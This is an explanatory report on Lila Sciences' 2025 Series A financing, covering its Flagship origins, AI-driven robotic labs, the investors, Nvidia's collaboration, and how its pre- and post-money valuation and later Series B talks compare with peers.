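# Lila Sciences' 2025 Series A: the investors, Nvidia's part and the billion-dollar valuation

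## What was Lila Sciences before its Series A?

Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts company that builds AI systems and robotic laboratories for scientific research, raised $235 million in September 2025 and another $115 million in October. Together these made up its Series A, the financing round after a start-up's first, and brought its total funding to $550 million and its valuation to more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025).

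The public had known about Lila for only six months when the company received the first of those sums, though Lila was older than that.

### Flagship Pioneering and Lila's origin

Lila came out of Flagship Pioneering, a Massachusetts firm that thinks up biotechnology companies, staffs them and funds them itself. Its best-known creation is Moderna, which made one of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Noubar Afeyan, Flagship's founder and chief executive, said in *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for ‘entrepreneuring’* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) that the firm had created 118 companies over 25 years.

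Flagship Pioneering's *Process*, the firm's account of its method, describes four stages in a company's development. Staff scientists start with "What if...?" questions, which Flagship calls explorations, and work through 80 to 100 of them a year. A promising one becomes a prototype company, or ProtoCo, which has a number instead of a name. "That way, we can kill them," Afeyan told Edgecliffe-Johnson. A founding team tries to make the science work in the laboratory, and Flagship shuts the ProtoCo down if it doesn't. A ProtoCo that survives becomes a NewCo, which gets a name and a large commitment of Flagship's money, and recruits a board and a chief executive. It seeks outside investors only at the last stage, as a GrowthCo.

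It is hard to tell how many prototypes Flagship kills. By the firm's own account, there are eight to ten ProtoCos and six to eight NewCos a year, so most prototypes survive. Afeyan's figures from November 2025 are about 15 ProtoCos a year, of which six or seven become companies a year or two later, so more than half do not survive. Flagship itself picks the question, runs the tests and decides whether the answer deserves more money, so a company can get quite far before anyone without a stake in it has looked at the data.

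Lila started as two such projects, one in materials science and one in biology. Flagship's leadership merged them in 2023 because they had the same aim and were trying to hire the same people, according to *Lila Sciences* (Nangia, 2025), a profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. The company then worked in stealth, meaning that it did not announce itself. Lila's own accounts differ slightly on how long this lasted. *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (Lila Sciences, 2025) gives two years in stealth, while the launch letter, *Join Our Mission* (von Maltzahn, 2025), gives "about three years" of work inside Flagship. The longer figure probably includes the two projects before the merger.

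The letter's author, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, is Lila's co-founder and chief executive, and he has spent nearly his whole career at Flagship. He joined in 2009, a year before he finished his doctorate, judging by his Flagship biography and the degree dates in MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey von Maltzahn*. He is now a general partner and helps run the firm's investments. Flagship Pioneering's *Geoffrey von Maltzahn* lists the companies he helped to start, including Indigo Agriculture, which sells crops treated with beneficial microbes, and Seres Therapeutics, where he led the discovery of the first drug based on gut microbes to report positive results from a late-stage trial. Together, his companies have "achieved over $10 billion" in market value, according to the biography. That figure is a sum of valuations the companies reached, not the money returned to investors or what the companies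 are worth now.

The same biography lists several other jobs for him, including chief innovation officer at Indigo and chief executive of "multiple new stealth" companies. Milken Institute's *Geoffrey von Maltzahn* still listed him as Lila's chief executive in 2026. Afeyan, Flagship's head, is Lila's chairman. Flagship also invested in Lila, and one of its partners, von Maltzahn, ran the company.

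Several of Lila's senior people had also worked together at Generate:Biomedicines, a Flagship company that uses machine learning and automated experiments to design protein drugs. Von Maltzahn co-founded it with Molly Gibson, a co-founder of Lila and its president of "future science" at launch, and Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer. Lila can be seen as an attempt to apply Generate's approach to chemistry, materials and the rest of biology.

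### The experiment loop

Lila calls its goal scientific superintelligence. In IBM's *The scientific sprint*, von Maltzahn defined the term as AI that outperforms people at every step of the scientific method. To get there, Lila wants AI to run the whole research cycle and learn from each round.

Suppose a customer wants a cheaper catalyst for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, a job that usually takes platinum or iridium. The loop would go roughly like this:

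1. A model trained on scientific papers and on earlier experiments proposes a hypothesis, say that a certain mixture of common metals will work nearly as well.
2. The model designs an experiment to check it: which mixtures to make, in what proportions, and what to measure.
3. Robots carry the materials between workstations and make the samples, and instruments take the measurements.
4. The measurements go back into the model as training data, including those from samples that failed, and the next hypothesis starts from there.

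The training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts turn out. It works best where each attempt can be scored easily. A computer can check a chess move or a line of code, but someone has to make a catalyst to find out whether it works. In Lila's scheme, a laboratory that the company calls an AI Science Factory supplies the score. In *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, von Maltzahn (2025) described the result as "a large-scale verifier for scientific reasoning".

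In the launch letter, von Maltzahn argued that models need to learn from more than text because there is "more in the universe than what is on the internet". Nangia points out that published papers tend to leave out failures and much of the detail, and that even a very good model's predictions need checking. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, whose high-confidence predictions in early 2024 still had nearly twice the error of structures determined by experiment.

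This is a better argument for doing experiments than for doing them in three sciences at once under one roof. Other companies, such as Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos, had already automated particular laboratory techniques. But according to Nangia's profile, it is unproven that robots can handle very different kinds of test in a single pipeline, let alone across whole disciplines.

The phrase "fully autonomous labs" in Lila's launch announcement described the company's aim. Von Maltzahn wrote in September 2025 that Lila's first factory had closed the loop across hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments. Three months later, Nangia described that factory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as still in development, with scientists supervising the machines. Both accounts can be true, since machines can run many experiments under human supervision.

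### Why the loop costs more than software

Lila has to pay for laboratories as well as the staff and computing that a software company needs. Computing alone can be very expensive. Nangia cites an estimate of $110 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A software company can copy a working program for almost nothing, but Lila has to pay to build and equip each new laboratory. A second laboratory may also need different instruments from the first, because biology and materials science don't use the same ones.

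Automating a laboratory costs more than the purchase price of the equipment. An average industrial robot cost about $22,000 in 2022, half of what it cost in 2011. But programming the robot and fitting it into a working system account for 50 to 70% of the cost of using one, by Nangia's figures. If the robot's price makes up the rest, the total is between $44,000 and $73,000. Maintaining laboratory instruments costs another 10 to 20% of their purchase price every year, so $50 million of equipment would need $5 million to $10 million a year. Some hypotheses will also require instruments that nobody sells, and Lila has already had to build a few.

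In the third quarter of 2025, Lila leased 235,500 square feet of laboratory space in Cambridge, the largest such lease in Greater Boston that quarter. The market favored tenants, with a record 27.7% of the area's laboratory space vacant.

All this is harder to finance because Lila has to spend most of the money before a customer has a reason to pay. It must build the laboratory to produce the data, then use the data to improve the model. Lila planned to work with other companies rather than develop its own drugs, and it announced its first group of customers only in October 2025, alongside the end of the Series A.

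### The $200 million seed round

Flagship Pioneering (2025) publicly introduced Lila in March 2025 and announced $200 million of "committed seed capital" for it. Seed capital is the money from a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. "Committed" means that the investors had promised the money, but not necessarily paid all of it.

Flagship was one of the investors. The other eight were:

- General Catalyst, March Capital, Altitude Life Science Ventures, Modi Ventures and Blue Horizon Advisors, all investment firms;
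- ARK Venture Fund;
- the State of Michigan Retirement System, a public pension fund;
- a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which invests the emirate's wealth.

Lila's $200 million seed round was the size of a much later funding round, and its investors unusually included a pension fund and a sovereign fund. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), say companies often raise seed money from friends and family, wealthy individuals or early-stage funds to pay for product development and market research. Flagship did not disclose the valuation or how much each investor put in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $200 million came from independent investors and how much came from Flagship, which created Lila.

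Lila already had achievements to announce. It said that its platform had beaten human or existing AI benchmarks in several fields, and gave these examples:

- language models with state-of-the-art reasoning on scientific problems;
- designs for genetic medicines that outperformed products on the market;
- hundreds of new antibodies, peptides and other molecules that bind to drug targets;
- catalysts for making hydrogen without platinum-group metals, at a fraction of the usual cost;
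- a material for capturing carbon dioxide that outdid the leading products.

These results would be remarkable for a company two or three years old, but Lila published no data for the laboratory findings, and Nangia still had none to report in December 2025. The seed investors may have seen more in private than the list of results Lila made public.

The trade publication BioPharma Dive reported the launch with some reserve, noting that some people in biotechnology expected AI to matter less than its backers did, partly because good biological data are scarce. It also noted that drug companies were increasingly outsourcing AI work instead of building it in-house. The scarcity of data is, if anything, Lila's own argument for running experiments, and the outsourcing might help Lila too, since it hoped to be the outside supplier. Gibson told the publication that the platform was not meant to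 replace researchers.

### The financing terms, with an example

The news about Lila's later rounds relies on a handful of terms, and an invented company makes them easier to follow. Its founders and staff hold 6 million shares. (That includes shares set aside for future employee options, which the law firm Perkins Coie also counts in its own worked example.)

In the **seed round**, investors buy 2 million new shares at $1 each. The company gets $2 million and now has 8 million shares.

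A year later it raises a **Series A** at $2 a share. The **lead investor** negotiates the price and other terms, and usually writes one of the largest cheques. Two investors who share the job are co-leads. At that price, the 8 million existing shares are worth $16 million. This is the **pre-money valuation**, the value put on the company before the new cash comes in. The company sells 2 million new shares for $4 million, which brings the **post-money valuation** to $20 million.

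The investors need not all pay on the same day. A **close** is the point at which a group of them signs and the sale goes through, and a round can have more than one. Say that investors buy 1.5 million of the new shares at a first close and 500,000 at a second close a month later:

| | Price per share | New cash | Shares afterwards | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round | $1 | $2 million | 8 million | $8 million |
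| Series A, first close | $2 | $3 million | 9.5 million | $19 million |
| Series A, second close | $2 | $1 million | 10 million | $20 million |

The valuation rises by $1 million between the two closes because the company has another $1 million in the bank. The share price is the same, and nobody has changed their mind about what the business is worth.

It also matters whether a reported valuation is pre-money or post-money, and press reports often give the number without a label. Investors who put in $4 million at "a $16 million valuation" own 20% of the company if the figure is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money. The SEC staff warn about this ambiguity in their glossary.

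A **unicorn** is a private company valued at $1 billion or more. Lila qualified at its first close, when Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) reported a valuation of roughly $1.23 billion and called the company the latest AI unicorn.

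## Who put up the $350 million, and what was it for?

On September 15, 2025, von Maltzahn announced the first close of Lila's Series A, in which at least 14 investors put in $235 million. Braidwell, a life sciences investment firm, and Collective Global, a more general one, co-led it. A month later Lila announced a second close of $115 million, and the new investors included NVentures, the venture capital arm of the chipmaker Nvidia.

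### Who led the second close?

In its October announcement, Lila Sciences listed the new investors but did not name a lead. But the deal database MergerLinks lists NVentures as the lead investor in a $115 million round, and Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, wrote that new investors "including Nvidia's venture arm" led it.

The databases that list Nvidia as the lead are probably wrong. The law firm Goodwin (2025), which advised Lila on the deal, named Braidwell and Collective Global as co-leads of the whole $350 million and listed NVentures among the other participants. Lila had good reason to call Nvidia the lead if it could. A second close also often has no lead of its own, because the new investors join on terms that the first group negotiated. Sacra also got the order of events wrong in a June 2026 version of its profile, which has Braidwell and Collective Global joining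 in October, a month after Lila had announced them.

The dates also differ by a few days. Lila's announcement of the second close is dated October 10, 2025. Fierce Biotech's *Lila Sciences adds Nvidia-backed $115M to series A* dates the same post to October 14, and a line that Lila later added to its September announcement gives October 15. Lila may have written the post on the 10th and published it a few days later. These are all announcement dates, and the investors could have signed earlier.

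### The full list

These are the investors that Lila named in its two announcements:

| Investor | Kind of investor | Close at which Lila named it | In the seed round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwell (co-lead) | Life-science fund | First | No |
| Collective Global (co-lead) | Investment firm | First | No |
| Flagship Pioneering | Founder of Lila; life-science investor | First | Yes |
| Altitude Life Science Ventures | Life-science fund | First | Yes |
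| General Catalyst | General venture fund | First | Yes |
| March Capital | General venture fund | First | Yes |
| Modi Ventures | Venture fund for technology and biology | First | Yes |
| Alumni Ventures | General venture fund | First | No |
| Common Metal | General venture fund | First | No |
| ARK Venture Fund | Fund open to the public | First | Yes |
| State of Michigan Retirement System | Public pension fund | First | Yes |
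| NGS Super | Australian pension fund | First | No |
| Subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Sovereign fund | First | Yes |
| Mathers Foundation | Foundation | First | No |
| Dara Holdings | Private investment company | In October, as an "existing" investor | No |
| NVentures | Company (Nvidia's venture arm) | Second | No |
| Analog Devices | Company (chipmaker) | Second | No |
| IQT | Government-linked investor | Second | No |
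| Catalio Capital Management | Life-science fund | Second | No |
| Dauntless Ventures | General venture fund | Second | No |
| Pennant Investors | Investment firm | Second | No |
| Members of Peter Diamandis's Abundance program | Group of individuals | Second | No |

Lila also mentioned "several individual believers" and other new investors without naming them. It called Dara Holdings an existing investor in October, but von Maltzahn had not mentioned Dara when he listed investors in September. He introduced that list with the word "including", so he may have left Dara off.

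All of the nine seed investors except Blue Horizon Advisors invested again in the Series A. Their return is a mildly good sign, because they had already had some time to watch the company from the inside. But they also wanted to protect their existing shares, which would have lost value if Lila had run short of money.

Braidwell and Collective Global, which co-led the round, are better evidence of outside interest. Lila did not name either firm among its seed investors, so both were apparently new to the company. This partly answers the worry that Flagship was the main judge of its own company.

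Lila did not disclose how much any investor put in. If NVentures invested only at the second close, it paid less than $115 million, or less than a third of the Series A, because it shared that close with five other firms and the Abundance group. Earlier investors may have added money too. Nvidia's investment could have been quite small, even though its name was in the headlines.

Lila also said in its announcement that its backers included large investors with "more than $2T in assets under management". That figure covers everything the investors manage, nearly all of which is already in other companies, bonds or property. The whole Series A is less than 0.02% of $2 trillion, so investors of that size could easily afford to back Lila again, but they have not promised to.

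### The less usual investors

Most of the names in the table are venture funds, whose business is to buy shares in start-ups. Some of the others need explaining.

**Analog Devices** makes chips that turn physical measurements, such as temperature or pressure, into digital signals, an obvious fit for a company filling laboratories with instruments. Lila described the investment as part of Flagship's existing partnership with Analog Devices, so the chipmaker seems to have come to the deal through Flagship. That makes its investment weaker evidence of independent interest in Lila than one from a company with no such tie.

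**IQT**, formerly In-Q-Tel, is a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Dakota, a firm that sells data about investors, calls it the CIA's venture fund. Lila said its new investors brought "conviction in Lila's role in national security", by which it meant new materials for computing, energy and infrastructure. Lila did not say what the agencies hoped to get.

Von Maltzahn made the security argument himself at a conference in June 2026, saying that falling below an adversary in "scientific intelligence" would be an almost unimaginable disadvantage for a company or a country (Lazarus, 2026, *AI drug discovery leaders warn U.S. health funding cuts risk falling behind*). Lila's shareholders also include an arm of a foreign state, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority that first invested in the seed round.

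**The retirement funds** are the State of Michigan Retirement System, which pays the pensions of the state's public employees, and NGS Super, an Australian fund with roots in private schools. Pension funds usually invest in start-ups through a venture fund, which spreads the money over many companies. Lila listed these two by name alongside the venture funds and said that the people its backers served included teachers and working parents. Lila's success or failure would affect these savers, though a large pension fund can put a little money into a risky company without endangering anyone's pension.

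Small investors could also have a stake through ARK Venture Fund, which, unlike most venture funds, sells its shares to the general public. The Abundance investors are members of a paid program for entrepreneurs run by Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions.

### Nvidia's work with Lila

Nvidia makes the chips used for much of the world's AI training. Lila said in October 2025 that its new investors would bring "technical collaborations" but did not say which investors or what kind of collaborations. Nvidia's part in them became public over the next year.

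Most of it concerns Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data, which is called post-training. That suits Lila, whose data come from its own experiments.

When Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, it named Lila among the organizations that would use the model, in Lila's case for AI agents that search the scientific literature and analyze data. In August, at the launch of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Nvidia wrote that Lila was helping to improve the model's reasoning in the physical and life sciences. By mid-October, Lila was also customizing a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for scientific discovery and search, according to Nvidia's *Open From Data Center to Desktop*. Nvidia has an interest in listing as many well-known users as it can in these launch announcements. They are good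 evidence that Lila uses the models, but they don't show how much it relies on them.

In June, Lila co-founder Ben Kompa gave a fuller account of the agents in Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* (2026). If a scientist wants a protein that sticks to a certain target, an agent first reviews the literature, using tools that run on another Nemotron model. It can then use BioNeMo, Nvidia's collection of biology models, to design new proteins and predict their structures. It can also run chemical simulations with ALCHEMI, another set of Nvidia tools. Lila's own models work alongside these. The agent sends the best candidates to the laboratory, and Lila uses the results to post-train its reasoning models, including Nemotron 3.

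So Nvidia supplies several parts of the system, but the experiments and the data from them are Lila's.

The clearest result came on November 16, 2026, when Nvidia released Nemotron for Science, a package of Super VL, a chemistry dataset and instructions for post-training. Nvidia listed Lila as a user, along with two other life-science companies, Terray Therapeutics and Therna. Lila had post-trained a version of Super VL and tested it on designing recipes for quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few millionths of a millimeter across. Their color depends on their size, so a recipe has to get the ingredients and conditions right. Lila's model scored 61% for accuracy, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and cost far less to run, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026).

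That is an impressive result for an open model of 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It is also what one would expect from Lila's theory, if the extra training used data from Lila's own laboratories. But it covers one task, and Lila had adapted its model to science, while GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model. 24/7 Wall St. does not give GPT-6 Astra's score, so the lead could be large or small, and it does not explain what counted as a correct recipe. The result would mean more if someone had made the dots and measured them than if the model had matched answers chemists already knew.

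24/7 Wall St. calls the chemistry dataset "effectively a loss leader", a product sold cheaply to bring in customers. On this view, laboratories such as Lila's start with Nvidia's free models and end up buying its chips to run them. Nemotron 3 Super offers some technical support for this. It uses a number format that lets it run up to four times as fast on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as on the previous generation, according to Nvidia's figures in SiliconANGLE (2026), so a laboratory needs recent Nvidia hardware to get the best out of it.

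Kimberly Powell, who runs Nvidia's healthcare business, gave a different reason on stage with von Maltzahn in June 2026. According to Lazarus, she argued that applications across the life sciences could not thrive if every model were closed. Both reasons can be true, since an industry full of companies adapting open models would also need a lot of chips. Nvidia stands to gain from Lila's success as both a shareholder and a supplier. Sacra reported in June that NVentures was in talks to invest again.

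### What Lila planned to spend it on

In October 2025, Lila said it would use the money to improve its models' scientific performance, add more AI Science Factories, open its platform to customers, and hire. It did not say how much would go to each.

The laboratories are the most distinctive item. Lila said it wanted to produce more "scientific tokens" and have more instruments under AI control than any other company. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model learns from, and here they come from experiments. Lila also hoped to find new scaling laws. In language models, these describe how performance improves regularly with more data and computing, and Lila was betting that more experimental data would bring similar improvements.

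Lila told Reuters that leadership in AI for science would depend on owning the largest automated laboratory, not just the biggest data center. If so, it makes sense to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on laboratories before competitors catch up. But the funding rounds could not show whether Lila was right. A smaller company might learn nearly as much from fewer, better-chosen experiments, and then a good part of Lila's equipment would be an expensive way to collect data it did not need.

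In September, von Maltzahn wrote that Lila was opening "new hubs" in Boston, San Francisco and London to house staff and AI Science Factories. Fierce Biotech took this to mean that Lila was already building a factory in each city, which goes slightly beyond what he wrote. The laboratory space Lila leased in Cambridge, across the river from Boston, covers about four American football fields and is probably the Boston hub or a large part of it.

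It is less clear how far along the San Francisco and London factories are. Kompa's June 2026 post is not good evidence that either has opened. He described "our AI Science Factories" as working laboratories, where instruments for studying cells share space with x-ray machines for studying materials, whereas in September 2025 von Maltzahn had credited Lila's experiments to its "first" factory. But Kompa did not say where the factories were, and Lila was already using the plural before it had the Series A money.

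Von Maltzahn was looking to hire people in AI research, software, robotics, biology, chemistry, materials science and operations. This range follows from the decision to work on several sciences at once, since running experiments in each field and building the robots generally call for different specialists.

Lila planned to give customers access to its models and automated laboratories through business software. Reuters reported interest from companies in energy, semiconductors and drug development, though Lila did not name any. Von Maltzahn said Lila would leave clinical trials and scaling up energy technology to partners and to start-ups on its platform. That saves a great deal of money, because late-stage trials can cost more than a laboratory. But Lila then needs other companies to turn its discoveries into products, and they will want a share of the proceeds.

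## How was Lila valued at more than $1 billion?

Lila Sciences did not give a valuation in either of its Series A announcements. On September 13, 2025, Bloomberg reported a valuation of "roughly $1.23 billion". Three days later, Axios (2025) gave $1.2 billion in its newsletter on deals and labeled the figure pre-money, meaning the value before the new investment. In October, Lila told Reuters that the second close had raised its valuation to more than $1.3 billion. Goodwin, Lila's law firm, used the same figure for the Series A as a whole.

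The valuation seems to have climbed between September and October, but investors may have paid the same price per share both times.

### Pre-money or post-money?

Bloomberg's figure could be the value before the first $235 million came in or the value afterwards. Here is how the Series A works out in each case:

| | If $1.23 billion was post-money | If $1.23 billion was pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Series A | $995 million | $1.23 billion |
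| After the first close ($235 million) | $1.23 billion | $1.465 billion |
| After the second close ($115 million) | $1.345 billion | $1.58 billion |
| Part of Lila that the $350 million bought | 26% | 22% |

The $1.23 billion and the sums raised are reported figures. The rest is inference, which assumes that investors paid the same price per share at both closes and that Lila issued no other shares between them.

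The post-money reading is probably right. "More than $1.3 billion" is a normal way to describe a valuation of $1.345 billion, whereas a company valued at $1.58 billion would surely have told Reuters "more than $1.5 billion". The post-money reading also makes the $1.23 billion figure easier to explain. If Lila and its investors agreed on a round $1 billion before the new money, adding $235 million gives $1.235 billion.

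The main evidence on the other side is Axios's label. Axios covers deals every day and presumably knows the difference, and it quoted von Maltzahn in the same item. But if Axios was right, Lila and its lawyers both understated the final valuation by more than $200 million, a mistake companies tend not to make about themselves.

If the valuations are post-money, October's rise was just the added cash. Even if "more than $1.3 billion" meant $1.4 billion, the share price would have risen by less than 5% in the month. There is no sign in these figures that Nvidia's arrival made Lila more valuable, though a reader could easily conclude that it did from Reuters's headline, which put the new valuation next to Nvidia's backing.

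The whole second close bought 8.6% of Lila if the valuation was post-money, or 7.3% if it was pre-money. NVentures bought only part of that, so Nvidia's stake must be smaller.

### What the valuation measures

A valuation like this is the price per share that the newest investors paid, multiplied by the total number of shares. In October 2025, investors bought less than a tenth of Lila, and nobody had offered to buy the rest at that price.

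A buyer for the whole company might pay more than the valuation to get control of it, or much less. Investors in a round like this also usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to take their money back before the founders and staff get anything if the company is sold cheaply. Lila has not published its terms. In a hypothetical $700 million sale, at about half its valuation, the Series A investors would get 26% of the price, or $182 million, if every share received the same amount. With the usual preference, they could take back their full $350 million, leaving $350 million for everyone else. (This ignores any similar right that the seed investors have.) The founders' shares are therefore worth less than the investors' shares, but the valuation counts them at the same price.

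The $1.345 billion valuation included the $350 million Lila had just raised. The investors therefore valued the rest of the company, including its laboratories, models, staff and any remaining seed money, at $995 million.

Investors valued Lila on what it might become rather than on its revenue, which it had not disclosed. They could think $1.3 billion a fair price even if they thought Lila would probably fail to build scientific superintelligence. For example, a 5% chance of a company worth $27 billion has an expected value of $1.35 billion, even if the company is worth nothing in the other 95% of cases. In practice, investors would want better odds than that, because they have to wait years for their money and later rounds will shrink their share.

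Independent checks on Lila's valuation are hard to find. Premier Alternatives, a broker for shares in private companies, listed Lila at $1.3 billion in December 2025 but showed no shares for sale, past transactions or share price. It had apparently copied the valuation from the news. It also put Lila's total funding at $435 million, which leaves out the second close, although the $1.3 billion valuation includes it.

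Regulatory filings would be better but limited evidence. US companies that sell shares privately usually file a notice with the SEC, called Form D, which reports how much they raised but not their valuation. A filing by Lila could therefore confirm the $350 million, but not whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. ARK Venture Fund, which invested in both of Lila's rounds, sells its own shares to the public and so must report the value of its holdings. But funds often value a private company at the price of its latest round, in which case ARK's figure would be based on the same valuation.

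### How similar companies were priced

Lila's round was very large for a Series A. The Axios newsletter issue that covered its first close also listed seven other Series A rounds. The largest of those was $120 million for Dyna Robotics, which makes robots for businesses and also took money from NVentures. Lila's first close alone was nearly twice that size. Two health companies on the list raised $50 million each, one of them to build automated IVF laboratories.

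The same list includes Nothing, a London smartphone maker that raised $200 million at a $1.3 billion valuation. That was Nothing's Series C, two stages later than Lila's round, and the company was already selling phones. Investors valued Lila about as highly before it had disclosed any sales.

Lila's price was less unusual among companies trying to automate science, though. Reuters reported that Periodic Labs, founded by former Google DeepMind and OpenAI researchers to build an AI scientist, raised $300 million in the same month as Lila's first close, but did not give its valuation. Still, two such companies raising that much within weeks of each other suggests that investors were competing to get into the field, which tends to push prices up.

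Warp Sciences is a more useful comparison because its valuation is specified as post-money. Warp makes and tests variations of a drug company's promising molecules, and records its chemists at work to train robots that will take over more of the job. In October 2026 it raised a $215 million Series A at a post-money valuation of $865 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026). Warp was therefore valued at $650 million before the investment, and the investors got about 25% of the company, much the same share as Lila's investors got.

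Investors valued Warp at $650 million when it had about 20 employees, a laboratory in South San Francisco and no disclosed customers. Its co-founder Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's chief product officer, had reportedly wanted to raise about $150 million and raised about $215 million. By that standard, Lila's $995 million valuation was not extravagant, because Lila was working on three sciences instead of one and had been running experiments for at least two years.

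However, Warp raised its money a year later, when investors may have been paying more for this sort of company. The comparison also can only show that Lila's price was in line with the market. Warp's backers made much the same bet as Lila's, that AI for science is mainly held back by a lack of experimental data, and both companies were overpriced if that is wrong.

### The $8.5 billion talks

Less than eight months after the Series A ended, Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), published on June 3, reported that the company was in talks to raise about $2 billion in a Series B at a far higher valuation. This time the valuation, $8.5 billion, was clearly pre-money. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that NVentures and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, were anchoring the round, meaning that they would put in large sums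 and give others the confidence to join. Lila and CalPERS declined to comment.

Adding the new money gives a post-money valuation of about $10.5 billion, as Sacra calculated the same month. At that valuation, the new investors would own about 19% of Lila.

How big a jump this would be depends on what one compares:

| | If Lila was worth $1.345 billion in October 2025 | If Lila was worth $1.58 billion in October 2025 |
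|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion, before the new cash | 6.3 times | 5.4 times |
| $10.5 billion, with the new cash | 7.8 times | 6.6 times |

The upper row is the relevant one for existing shareholders because it excludes the $2 billion that new investors would put in. On paper, the shares that cost $350 million in the Series A would be worth about $2.2 billion, or $1.9 billion on the pre-money reading. The gain would be somewhat smaller if Lila had issued more shares in the meantime, for example to new employees.

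Lila did not name CalPERS among the investors in its earlier rounds, so CalPERS's interest would be a fresh judgment of the company. NVentures is already a shareholder and is the arm of a supplier, so its judgment is less independent.

Investors were paying even more elsewhere in the field. In early November, Dina (2026) reported in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, was seeking $5 billion at a valuation that could reach $50 billion. The company had not yet tested any of its drugs in people. It raised the $5 billion later that month, according to Dina (2026) in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*.

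The $8.5 billion and $50 billion valuations are hard to compare because Isomorphic concentrates on designing molecules by computer, while Lila has to build and run laboratories. Sacra expects Lila's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its services, to be well below a software company's. If so, Lila would need more revenue than a software company to justify the same valuation. Lila might make up some of the difference by taking a stake in what it discovers. Sacra says that in one service, Creation, Lila carries out a whole research project for a customer and may sometimes receive intellectual property or shares in a new company as part of its payment.

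In December 2026 Amazon committed up to $100 million to Amazon Discovery Labs, a program in which its researchers will use Lila's AI and robotic laboratories, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026). This gives a rough idea of what one large customer might spend, though it is unclear how much will go to Lila, or over how many years. Even if Lila received all of it in a single year, a valuation of $8.5 billion would be 85 times that amount. Lila would need many more customers of that size, or a valuable discovery of its own, to justify that valuation.

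### Has the Series B closed?

The evidence on the Series B conflicts. Nasdaq Private Market's *Lila Sciences Stock*, a page on a private-share marketplace, lists two Series B entries dated July 31, 2026, one for $1.825 billion and one for $175 million. They total $2 billion, which matches Bloomberg's report. The page also names CalPERS among Lila's investors. If the page is right, the round closed two months after the talks became public.

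But in December, Reuters reported that Lila was in talks to raise money at a valuation much higher than $1.3 billion, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*. Reuters cited a person with direct knowledge of the talks. Faisal mentions no funding round after October 2025.

The more likely explanation is that Lila had not completed its Series B by early December and that $8.5 billion was a price still under discussion. Nasdaq Private Market may have recorded a planned round as a finished one. It gives no outside source for the entries, shows share prices only to visitors who have signed up, and seems to list Nvidia's venture arm twice under different names. Its Series B entries still deserve some weight, because it got the amounts of both Series A closes right. Both accounts could be right if Lila closed its Series B quietly in July and was already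 negotiating another round by December, but it would be strange for a company that announced both parts of a $350 million round to keep quiet about $2 billion.

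## How did the press read the rounds, and what has happened since?

Journalists disagreed about what kind of company Lila was. Bloomberg described it as a new AI unicorn and Reuters as a bet on experimental data, while the pharmaceutical press wrote about a very large biotech financing. Axios doubted the idea behind the company.

### AI company, data company or biotech?

Bloomberg called Lila both a biotechnology company and an AI unicorn. It described AI models trained on academic literature, with laboratories to test the models' hypotheses, and by that description the models are the product.

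A month later, Reuters gave nearly the opposite reading. It contrasted Lila with AI labs that train language models on internet data, "a resource some experts say is nearly exhausted", and presented Lila's experiments as a source of data that nobody else has.

Lila's loop produces both models and data, but the risk to an investor depends on which matters more. If Lila is mainly a model company, a better general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google could overtake it. If it is mainly a data company, someone else's better model could even help, because Lila can train that model further on its own results. Lila has since done roughly this with Nvidia's Nemotron models, so the Reuters reading has held up better.

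The trade press wrote about drugs. Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs* introduced the September round as an attempt to get past the limits of drug discovery. It also pointed out that Lila's chief scientist is George Church, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who is known for ambitious projects such as bringing back extinct species. pharmaphorum's *Lila Sciences' $235m first round, and other biofinancings* put Lila at the top of a list of recent biotech rounds, where it looks rather out of place:

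| Company | Raised | Leading project |
|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | $235 million | AI agents that design and check proteins, nucleic acids and diagnostics |
| Odyssey Therapeutics | $213 million | Ulcerative colitis drug in a phase 2 (mid-stage) trial |
| Ollin Biosciences | $100 million | Eye drug in an early trial against Roche's Vabysmo |
| ARTHEx Biotech | $87 million | Drug for an inherited muscle disease, in an early trial |
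| Dualitas | $65 million | Antibodies for allergy and arthritis, not yet in trials |
| YolTech Therapeutics | $45 million | Gene-editing therapy for amyloidosis, in an early trial |

The other five companies each have specific drugs, which investors can judge by how many patients need them, how likely they are to work and what they would sell for. Lila raised more than any of these companies without naming a drug, so its investors had to judge its method instead.

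pharmaphorum also called von Maltzahn a former Flagship partner. Fierce Biotech and Flagship's own biography have him as a current one, so the slip makes Lila look more independent of Flagship than it was.

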